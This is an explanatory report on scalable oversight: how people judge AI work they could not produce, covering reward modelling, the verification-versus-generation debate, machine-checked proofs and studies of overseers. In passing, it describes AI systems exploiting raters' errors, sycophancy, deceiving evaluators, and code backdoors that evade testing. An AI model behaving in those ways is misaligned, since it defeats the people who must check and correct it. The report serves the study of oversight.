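# Judging AI work that people could not have produced themselves: what overseers need, and how their judgement is trained and measured

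## Why are people asked to judge AI work they could not have done?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people judge what an AI system produces, and their verdicts help to train the system, test it, or approve or reject its work. These people are overseers, though researchers who run experiments usually call them "raters" or "judges". An overseer may be a crowdsourcing worker paid by the hour to pick the better of two chatbot answers, or a senior engineer who approves code that an AI agent wrote overnight.

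Almost any literate adult could tell good answers from bad ones when chatbots wrote short, clumsy text. AI systems now also write proofs, software and research that the people responsible for them often could not have produced, yet developers still ask people to judge the work. One reason is that machines can grade only part of it. A program can run a test suite or compare a final number with an answer key, and training on such automatic checks has worked well for mathematics and code. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this success is hard to extend to anything as varied as human values. For example, a test suite cannot check whether a chatbot dealt kindly with a grieving user, because the quality of that answer depends mostly on what people think of it.

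People also notice things that models miss. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, put 3,957 safety-related questions to small panels of online raters and to Anthropic's Sonnet model. Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly and the panels 62.5%, but on 12.7% of the questions the panel was right and Sonnet was wrong. A developer who dropped the panel would lose those correct answers.

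### Where the verdicts go

The best-known use of human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). In the form used for chatbots, a model writes two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and fit a second model to them, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, the reward r. The usual fitting rule treats the gap between two rewards as a prediction of what the rater will choose:

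probability that the rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, the reward model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. If answer A's reward is one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Then the original model writes new answers, most of which nobody reads. The reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the original model towards answers that score well.

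The formula contains no term for whether A is correct. The reward estimates what raters pick, so it tracks correctness only as far as the raters do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) likewise argues that preference data and written principles are both proxies for what people want, and that both can miss it. Later training methods change where people contribute but still rely on them. Direct preference optimisation trains directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. In constitutional AI, a model does much of the comparing, but it follows principles that people wrote.

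Developers also rely on human judgement to decide whether a model is fit for release. People grade the model's answers, write the answer keys that automatic graders use, try to provoke bad behaviour, and read transcripts for signs of deception. A mistake at this stage doesn't change the model, but it may lead the developer to release an unsafe one.

Once a model is in use, people review its work, such as when a doctor reads a letter it drafted or an engineer approves its code change. They also review its conduct. For systems that might be working against their operators, AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, expects that automated filters will check the system's actions first and that any response with serious downsides will ultimately need a person's confirmation. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and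 colleagues, 2026) finds human judgement at every stage of the modern training pipeline, starting with data curation.

### Knowledge, skill and time

An output can be beyond its overseer in different ways, and three invented cases will serve to keep them apart.

A rater with no medical training compares two answers to a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin and whose doctor has just prescribed fluconazole, an antifungal drug. One answer says the combination is fine. The other warns that fluconazole slows the breakdown of warfarin, so the patient may bleed unless the doctor adjusts the dose and monitors the patient's blood closely. The warning is right, but both answers read well, and the rater lacks the small amount of knowledge that would let a pharmacist choose between them in seconds.

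A graduate student in mathematics checks a forty-page proof. On page 23, the argument swaps the order of a limit and an integral. The student knows the theorem that justifies such a swap and could recite its conditions, but does not see that the function here breaks one of them. A textbook would not help much, because the student already knows the material but lacks the skill to see where it applies.

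An experienced engineer has until the end of the afternoon to review a 15,000-line change to a payments system. The engineer could follow any function in it but doesn't have time to check the whole change. At ten seconds a line, one reading would take about 42 hours, and one reading is rarely enough because a fault may lie in how two distant files interact.

The cases are worth keeping apart because a remedy for one can be useless in another. A reliable reference would help the medical rater but do little for the student. An extra week would be enough for the engineer, but it wouldn't help the rater judge the two answers without something to look up. Real jobs tend to combine these shortages. AISI points out that people who audit AI-written code may often be unfamiliar with it, which leaves them short of knowledge as well as time.

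Time can be tight even when the task is small. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people check the accuracy of single sentences written by Google's Gemini, with web searches allowed. The raters averaged 25.2 sentences an hour, or less than two and a half minutes each. The researchers had screened the rater pool for general competence but not for fact-checking ability.

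The AI work that people are asked to review is getting longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. An overseer who checks such work by redoing it needs that much time for each piece.

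The exact lengths are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. So a model that manages a long benchmark task may manage far less in a real office. The overseer's problem does not depend on the larger estimates, because most reviewers don't have time to repeat even half a day of skilled work.

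People still do better than models at some tasks. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America reports two of the results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers rely most heavily on human verdicts for tasks like these, which have no automatic check, so it matters that people still have an advantage in at least some of them.

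### Five bottlenecks

Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision, and lack of expertise is only one of them. People's judgement is biased and shifts with context. They hold different values and disagree about them. Their attention is limited, and so is the amount of work they can get through. They are also limited in counterfactual reasoning (working out what would happen if things were different). Finally, they struggle to verify work beyond their expertise, which the paper calls "expertise-limited verification".

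Bias means errors that lean in one direction. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists some biases that psychologists have documented for decades. An irrelevant third option can change which of two things people prefer. Seeing a number beforehand can pull an estimate towards it. People also stop searching once they have found something good enough, as a tired engineer may do thousands of lines into a code review. Researchers have rarely applied this literature to the kind of open-ended text that chatbots produce.

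Contested values pose a different problem because there may be no error at all. Two doctors can agree on the risk of bleeding and disagree about how bluntly to tell the patient. Attention and throughput are problems of volume. AISI describes an auditor who watches a stream of AI activity in which almost everything is fine and must stay focused enough to catch the rare case that is not. Counterfactual reasoning is needed because a verdict often depends on something that has not happened. To approve the payments code, the engineer must imagine what it would do if two customers paid at the same instant.

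The medical rater and the student with the proof both face expertise-limited verification. The rest of this report is mainly about that problem and biased judgement. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a person who cannot check the substance of an answer still has to judge it somehow, and relying on its fluency, length or confident tone can bias the judgement. Both problems also arise only where a judgement can be wrong. AISI includes this condition in its statement of the problem, which says that the output has a quality someone could in theory know, even if nobody can see it straight away. Disputes over values do not always meet that condition.

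### Scalable oversight

The field that studies this difficulty is called scalable oversight. AISI defines scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding desired behaviour in AI systems when the behaviour is "beyond humans' ability to efficiently judge". The term also covers the methods proposed for solving this problem. Most of them try to turn a hard judgement into easier ones that a person can be trusted to make. For example, another AI might point out flaws in the answer, two AIs might argue opposite sides, or the overseer might receive the task in pieces. Google DeepMind prefers the name "amplified oversight" because, as Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" can also suggest merely getting through a large number of outputs.

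All of this relies on checking being easier than producing, at least once the task is split into pieces, and that is true of only some work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this problem for AI safety research itself. Existing methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each piece, but some pieces will be questions on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment proves. Splitting up the task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that holds for this kind of research.

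Researchers worry most about verdicts used in training, partly because of how the reward model's formula treats errors. If a clinic's reviewer wrongly approves the reassuring answer about fluconazole, one patient is in danger, and a pharmacist may still catch the mistake. In training, 100 raters might compare the same two answers. If 30 of them choose the wrong one by accident, the fitted reward still favours the warning by about 0.85 points, so their errors weaken the signal without reversing it. If 70 choose the reassuring answer because it reads better, the fitted reward favours that answer by the same margin. Adding another thousand raters of the same kind would only make this wrong estimate more precise, because more data averages out random errors but not errors that the raters share.

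The reward model then applies what it has learned to requests that no rater saw. If it has learned to favour reassurance over warnings, that can affect answers about other drugs, and perhaps answers about bridges. Shi and colleagues describe the outcome as rewarding behaviour that "looks good" without being good. Jain and colleagues give as examples misleading information and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. A system in training may also learn to exploit its judge's errors, which makes the problem worse than the arithmetic alone implies.

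There is some evidence that a narrow fault in training can have wide effects. The workshop proposal cites a paper in *Nature* (2026) in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that this could cause misaligned behaviour in a wide variety of settings, well outside programming. They chose the bad examples deliberately, whereas a reviewer who occasionally misses a security hole would introduce far fewer. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that the damage from the engineer's hurried approval would stay inside the payments system if that approval became training data.

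## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Scalable oversight depends on people being able to judge work that they could not have made. Jan Leike (2022) argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that they often can. Leike, then at OpenAI, was defending the company's plan to have AI systems do much of the research on AI safety while people evaluated the results. The plan relied on the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. If that is true, a person with some AI help has an advantage over an AI of similar ability, because the person has the easier job.

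A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid by looking for repeated digits, an example that Wei uses in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the more extreme example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. A computer can confirm the right answer in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible. Computer scientists define this difference exactly, using two classes of problems. NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class that it can solve quickly. ("Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it.

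Leike also found everyday cases where judging something is easier than producing it. Football fans can tell who is winning even if they could never play professionally, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. The most detailed evidence came from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that tested its reviewing by having separate committees judge the same papers. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. The committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and 94% of the time for the papers rated highest.

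Much of the 77% agreement could arise by chance, because most submissions are rejected. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, close to the conference's usual rate, would agree 62.5% of the time. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong if they share a prejudice. Still, 12 hours of reading did give the committees some information about 1,000 hours of work.

Leike also listed exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is yours. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test the contents without laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor products. An AI trying to deceive its evaluator may produce work that is much harder to judge than honest work. A reviewer who suspects that code contains a trojan can't safely run it to see what happens, so rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

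### Flaws that nobody notices

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks such exceptions are the normal case. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that the analogy with NP assumes its own conclusion, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking an answer can be harder than producing it. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

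Commenters on the post replied that a customer who wants a program that stops can reject any that is too tangled to follow and ask for a simpler version or a proof that it stops. This works well when the customer can see that something is unclear, but it doesn't help when a flawed program looks fine.

Wentworth's later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), is about flaws of this second kind. Wentworth argues that anyone who researches an object in their house in depth will usually find a flaw they would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. Wentworth expects safety research that people hand over to AI to go wrong in the same way, because people don't know what to look for. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, thinks checking is generally easy, in Wentworth's account. Wentworth puts the chance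 that Christiano is right about this at roughly zero, but still sees a significant chance that handing most alignment work to AI will succeed.

The evidence for such confidence is thin. The survey of household goods is based on impressions, and Wentworth concedes that a proper test would be costly. One commenter reported that learning more about popular products had instead mostly revealed clever design that a buyer would never notice. A buyer also needs only a fridge that is worth its price, not the best one possible. Some human judgements of AI work are similar, such as when a rater picks the better of two chatbot answers. Wentworth's objection has much more force when an engineer approves a change to a payments system, because the engineer is promising that it contains no serious flaws.

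The two sides came closest to a real test when they discussed software security. A commenter asked for an example of a security hole that people struggle to recognise even after someone has pointed it out. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and the commenter had found the tricks in its results fairly easy for a layperson to see once explained. Wentworth answered that such evidence would leave out flaws nobody had ever spotted. Both points can be true, because people can fail to find a flaw that they would recognise if someone explained it.

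### One bad step in two hundred

Suppose an argument has 200 steps and exactly one is wrong. A reader has time to check 20 steps, chosen at random, and if the wrong step is among them, the reader spots it 80% of the time.

chance of catching the flaw = 20/200 × 0.8 = 8%

If the reader is shown the right step, the chance rises to 80%. The reader is no more skilled than before but needs less time, because they no longer have to search for the step. AI critics, which point out possible flaws in another model's work, are meant to provide this help.

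The unaided reader's approval is very weak evidence that the argument is sound. A reader who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of such a flaw, checks 20 of the 200 steps and finds nothing should still put the chance at 48%. Checking all 200 would lower it to 17%. A critic's pointer to a flaw helps only when there is one. If the critic reports nothing, the argument may be sound, or the critic may have missed the flaw or withheld it.

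Careless work is much easier to catch. If 20 of the 200 steps were wrong, the same reader would find at least one error more than 80% of the time. A short review can separate sloppy papers from careful ones, which is most of what a conference or an employer needs. But the same review can be nearly useless for finding a single hidden mistake. It is hard to choose between Leike and Wentworth without knowing whether the overseer needs to screen out careless work or find a single error.

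The 8% figure also holds only if the flaw is equally likely to be in any step. An author who knows which steps readers tend to skip can put the flaw in one of those and push the figure towards zero. Some long arguments are even harder to check, because even an AI arguing against them can't identify which step is wrong.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians can now have a machine check all 200 steps. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its kernel, which does the checking, rejects the whole proof if any step does not follow. Translating mathematics into this form is called formalisation, and until recently it was slow work for specialists.

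*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026, writing 13 million lines of code. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 36,000 hours to read it, or some 18 working years. But a person who trusts Lean to check the proof needs to read only the statement of the theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

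The classification of finite simple groups was a harder test because its published proof had never been checked this way. The theorem gives a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, roughly 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) thought it hopeless to ask people to formalise anything so long, and proposed it as a standard challenge for AI. Two years later, engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that formalised the proof in 24 days and 43.1 million lines, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

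The agents' work exposed errors that human readers had missed. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom called 34 departures from the published record noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it a different way. These findings support Wentworth's view of hidden flaws, even in a subject where experts had every reason to look for them, and show how much a full check adds to expert reading.

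#### Reading the statement

Lean establishes that a formal statement follows from its axioms and definitions, but people still have to decide whether the statement says what they meant. This is much harder for some statements than for others. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long, so a specialist can check it carefully, and it uses the standard library's definition of the function. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) observes that this leaves little room for rigging.

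The classification takes more work to check because its list includes 16 infinite families of one type and 26 exceptional groups that fit no family, and each needs a correct definition. An error in one definition would change the theorem, and Lean would not detect it. A person also has to check the axioms behind a theorem, which Lean can list. Van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, wrote out the classification theorem in Lean years before anyone formalised its proof, and openly added an axiom that allowed proofs to be left out. With that axiom, Lean accepts any statement as proved, including a false one.

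On 6 October, OpenAI published the zeta proof among more than 700 manuscripts on 372 open problems. About 42% of the manuscripts came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, because of a sign error according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal at the frontier of mathematics. Avigad and colleagues found that many of the ordinary-language papers diverged from their formal versions, sometimes significantly, so a mathematician who read only the paper could believe a theorem that Lean had never checked.

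#### Understanding the proof

A correct proof may also be of little use. Avigad and colleagues, who are experts in formalisation, expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem. Buzzard is continuing to formalise a more modern proof. Avigad and colleagues describe a similar case from February 2026, when the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on packing spheres in higher dimensions. Lean accepted the code, and the team already working on that problem wanted to build on it. They tried to tidy it up, then found it better to throw it away and start again, still with plenty of AI help.

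People can believe a result before they understand it. OpenAI's model found solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, that become infinite in finite time. Avigad and colleagues call the written proof mostly incomprehensible but have little doubt that it is correct, because a Lean proof came with it.

Avigad and colleagues praise two other AI results, OpenAI's on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function, because mathematicians learned from both and built on them.

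There are not enough experts to check hundreds of results at once. Before the October release, OpenAI had taken advice from AGMAI, an unpaid, independent group of mathematicians concerned about the future of "deep human understanding" in their subject. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company promised better exposition in future. Its next release, on 26 October, included a proof of the Kakeya conjecture and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain problems take to solve. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described these manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results and advise on how to release them.

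That is a fair description of what remains to be done after Lean has finished, but it leaves much of the work to people outside the company. Signal Desk complained that the first release put the burden of checking on everyone else. Ten days after the second release, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) still faulted the company for a lack of transparency. Leech and colleagues had noted that only ten of the earlier proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, argued that without such details nobody could tell whether the system would work well in fields without automatic checks.

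The relative cost of producing and checking work has also changed since Leike compared 1,000 hours of writing with 12 hours of reviewing. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for a typical result in the first October release cost $100 to $1,000. A week of a mathematician's time costs more. So reading a proof may take less talent than a person would have needed to find it, but still cost more than the computing that produced it.

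### From tested code to forecasts

Code is the next easiest thing to check. Wei notes that a site like Instagram takes a team years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. However, tests cover only some inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 585 years. Ordinary use tends to reveal ordinary bugs, but it may miss a deliberate backdoor that responds to a single input. A formal proof can cover every input, but someone has to specify what the program should do, which Wentworth thinks can take as much work as writing the code. AI can now do much of the proving, but a person still has to judge whether the specification is right.

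A rater can check a factual claim that has a source by opening the source and comparing the two. The rater with the warfarin question could confirm the warning in a minute with a good reference on drug interactions. But the source may be mistaken, or the answer may leave something out. An answer that correctly cites three benefits of a drug but omits its one fatal risk contains no false sentence, so checking one sentence at a time, as the raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment did, would not reveal the omission.

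Research conclusions are harder to check because the document contains only part of the evidence. Wentworth's example is a paper claiming that the protein FoxO controls inflammation after a type of skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics or clumsily invented data, but can't tell from the paper alone whether the result is basically right. The strongest check is to repeat the study, which may take as much work as the original. Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluation is easier than generation for academic research too, including alignment research. The NeurIPS figures support a weaker claim, that reviewers partly agree about which papers deserve acceptance. Some AI safety research tasks have no clear test, even in principle.

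Long-range forecasts, unlike most answers, are harder to check than to produce. An AI can predict in a second how large the world economy will be in 2060, but nobody can check the prediction against the result until then. If the forecast is a probability, even the result is weak evidence of whether it was right, because a forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance may have been right even if it never happened. Before then, an overseer can check the data and the arithmetic, and look at how the forecaster did on shorter-range questions, though that record may not carry over to questions decades away.

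### What makes a check cheap

Checking saves the most effort when there is a written standard that is much shorter than the work and that people can recognise as what they want. For the zeta proof, people can read nine lines instead of 199 pages. Fridge buyers have no such standard, and Wentworth says that even a formal proof that one fridge was best would not help them, because they don't understand their own values well enough to check its assumptions.

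Checking is also easier when each part can be judged alone. A step in a Lean proof either follows or doesn't, regardless of the rest of the proof, but a fault in a payments system may exist only in how two files interact. Wentworth describes a product with 100 parts, each made by a different worker, where one bad part ruins the whole. If the product fails, nobody knows whose part was to blame, even in hindsight. Real-world feedback makes checking easy only if it comes soon, is safe to collect and shows where the mistake was.

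How easy a claim is to check depends as much on the kind of claim as on its subject. One example is enough to show that code has a security hole, and a sceptic can confirm it by breaking in. Showing that the code has no security holes means ruling them out for every possible input. Overseers who approve work usually rely on this second kind of claim, which is even harder to check if the producer has a reason to hide something.

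People who set a task can sometimes make the answer easier to check by restricting the form it takes. A commenter on Wentworth's earlier post noted that most websites don't let users post raw HTML, the code that web pages are written in, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. These sites instead offer a simpler formatting language in which harmful code is much easier to rule out. A developer can likewise reject anything from an AI except a Lean proof or a program simple enough to follow. The developer then loses any good work that can't take such a form, which at present includes most research conclusions and every long-range forecast.

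## What must an overseer know and be able to do?

Medical advice and research conclusions can't be checked with a Lean proof, so the quality of the check depends on the person making it. A well-known argument from psychology implies that people who could not have produced a piece of work will judge it badly.

### Judging without being able to do

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that in many fields people need the same knowledge to judge a performance as to give one. For example, people use the rules of grammar both to write a correct sentence and to recognise an incorrect one, so someone who doesn't know the rules will make mistakes and fail to see them, in their own writing or anyone else's.

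In one study, 84 Cornell students took a 20-question grammar test. Some weeks later, the 17 weakest and 19 strongest students came back and marked five other students' tests. The strong students' marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the weak students, where 1 would be a perfect match. The weak students' marks were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the strong students' by 1.8. After seeing better work than their own, the weak students still did not lower their opinion of themselves.

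In another experiment, learning to solve logic puzzles also taught the weakest students to judge their own answers. A typical puzzle showed four cards marked A, 7, B and 4, and asked which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. (The answer is A and 4.) After 140 students had tried ten of these puzzles, half of them read a short lesson on the logic. The weakest quarter of the students had solved almost none. Those in this quarter who read the lesson then correctly marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for those who didn't read it.

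Psychologists call the general finding the Dunning–Kruger effect, which University of Michigan's *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* describes as "often-cited and still-debated". One objection is that people with very low scores have little room to underestimate themselves, so some of their overconfidence is a statistical artefact. That objection doesn't explain why weak students were worse at marking other people's tests, which is the result that matters most for oversight. But that result comes from only 36 people, in a subject with clear rules.

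Kruger and Dunning described exceptions, such as basketball coaches who understand the game but lack the physical ability to dunk. The engineer reviewing a payments system, who lacks only time, is in a similar position. They also expected people to overrate themselves only where they know enough to come up with an answer. Hardly anyone believes they can translate Slovenian proverbs, for example. A rater who half remembers a pharmacology course may therefore be more likely to overrate their judgement of an answer about warfarin than one who has never heard of the drug.

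Another exception is what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call "interactional expertise", the ability to discuss a field as its specialists do, and to follow and assess their arguments, without being able to do the work. People acquire it by talking with specialists for a long time. Collins spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, and in one test, most of the specialists who read his answers to technical questions could not tell them from a physicist's. An overseer can therefore learn to judge work they could not do, but it may take years.

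### What a novice can go by

Most overseers don't have years to become experts in the work they judge. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a novice with this problem, who must choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records.

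Novices struggle to judge two experts' arguments directly, because they usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how strongly those premises support the conclusion. But they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which Goldman counts as some evidence of greater expertise. A quick, smooth reply is much weaker evidence, because practised debaters can give one without knowing more. It is weaker still from a chatbot, which replies quickly and smoothly on almost every subject.

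Agreement among experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A novice who gives a claim a 50% chance of being true should raise this to 80% when the expert, X, endorses it. If a second expert, Y, is just as good and reaches the same view independently, the chance rises to 94%. Goldman shows that the strength of the two endorsements together is

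[P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, false)]

If Y is equally likely to follow X whether the claim is true or false, the second fraction equals 1 and the novice should stay at 80%, no matter how many such followers there are. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle does not hold in general.

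Bias can be easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because some claims become easy to check later. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who has seen someone make many such predictions correctly has good reason to trust the next one. Overseers can score an AI in the same way, but an overseer who relied on the overall score alone would approve everything from a good system, including its mistakes, because the score doesn't show which answers are wrong.

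### Five competences

These arguments suggest that an overseer needs:

- **An understanding of the request**, including any requirements that nobody wrote down. Work can be flawless and still answer the wrong question.
- **Enough of the subject to follow the evidence.** Kruger and Dunning's results suggest that people without it will miss errors, though Collins and Evans's work suggests that it can fall short of being able to do the job.
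- **Knowledge of where this AI tends to fail.** This is a track record broken down by type of task, so that the overseer knows where to look.
- **A sense of their own reliability**, which tells them when to overrule the AI, when to defer to it and when to ask someone else.
- **The habit of looking for evidence against the work**, because a wrong answer that reads well gives no other reason to search.

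*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that an overseer who recognises a problem must also have the control to intervene. It also counts motivation among the human factors. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but an organisation can divide the work so that no one person needs every competence. For example, a specialist might check individual outputs while a developer watches for patterns of failure.

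### Knowing the request and the subject

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals at a large technology company as each worked with an AI agent for half an hour. The task, taken from a real hiring test for data scientists, was to build a model that would predict which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the written instructions stated, so participants had to construct a stand-in for leaving and consider what a model based on it could show.

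Left to itself, the agent reasoned circularly, using certain columns of the data to decide who counted as a leaver and then using the same columns to predict who would leave. For example, if it counted everyone who worked long hours as a leaver, it could "predict" leaving almost perfectly from hours worked. Such a model can look more than 90% accurate even if it is useless for learning who actually leaves.

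The researchers classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' ratings of their own data-science skills. They assessed how well each person understood the model they had just built. Experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. Four of seven experts could explain which information their model used, compared with one of ten novices. But the novices' notebooks, which contained the code and results, were more complete on average than the experts'. Two designers handed in fully complete notebooks and scored zero for understanding.

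Three of the eight experts and five of the 12 novices could not answer a more basic question, whether the data recorded who had left. People who don't know this cannot judge the model, however much they know about statistics.

Expertise also helped little when people didn't use it. Three of the experts scored zero for understanding. One expert handed the work to three AI subagents, chose not to look at the intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reading the result. Across the whole group, people who kept more of the decisions for themselves understood more (a correlation of 0.73) but finished less (−0.59). This doesn't prove that involvement produced understanding, since people who already understood the task may have found it easier to stay involved. The study covered 20 people from one company, who rated their own expertise, and Ma and colleagues present the findings as hypotheses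 for larger studies.

### Looking for evidence against the work

Fifteen of the participants ended up with a trained model. Eleven of these models contained the circular argument, and none of the people responsible (four of the six experts with a model and seven of the nine novices) noticed it. The experts understood much more about their models on average, but most of them still missed the most important flaw. Only two participants, both data scientists, noticed it or deliberately avoided it. The others had a clue in their models' very high accuracy, which is suspicious when the data doesn't contain the thing the model is supposed to predict.

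The same weakness appeared when participants reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. About 70% noticed that it had wrongly excluded people who didn't use a certain tool, an exclusion stated in the text. Nobody noticed that the text discussed the meaning of a negative correlation when the figure was −0.005, which is practically zero. Almost nobody caught errors of this kind, which required comparing a claim with the number beside it.

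Careful reading did not make up for a lack of understanding. One designer kept going through the agent's output while admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Two other participants had the AI check the work, by getting agents to criticise one another or by asking whether the notebook met every requirement. Both ended up with complete notebooks that contained the circular argument.

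Experienced engineers also skip this kind of checking. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work, 13 of whom had programmed for at least seven years. Many used shortcuts when reviewing. If the agent's plan looked right, they assumed that the code followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas, some simply trusted the agent. One developer reviewed every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and released it because the lines "looked legit".

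An overseer who checks only the plan won't see where the code departs from it, and one who relies on tests will miss any fault they don't cover. One developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. By Goldman's formula, this helps only if the second agent is less likely to agree when the first is wrong than when it is right. Agents built on similar models may well make the same mistake.

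Dhanorkar and colleagues think developers need these shortcuts because agents produce so much code. The developers they interviewed did not always use them. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. The interviews can't show how many faults the developers missed, because nobody checked the code afterwards.

### Knowing the AI's limits and your own

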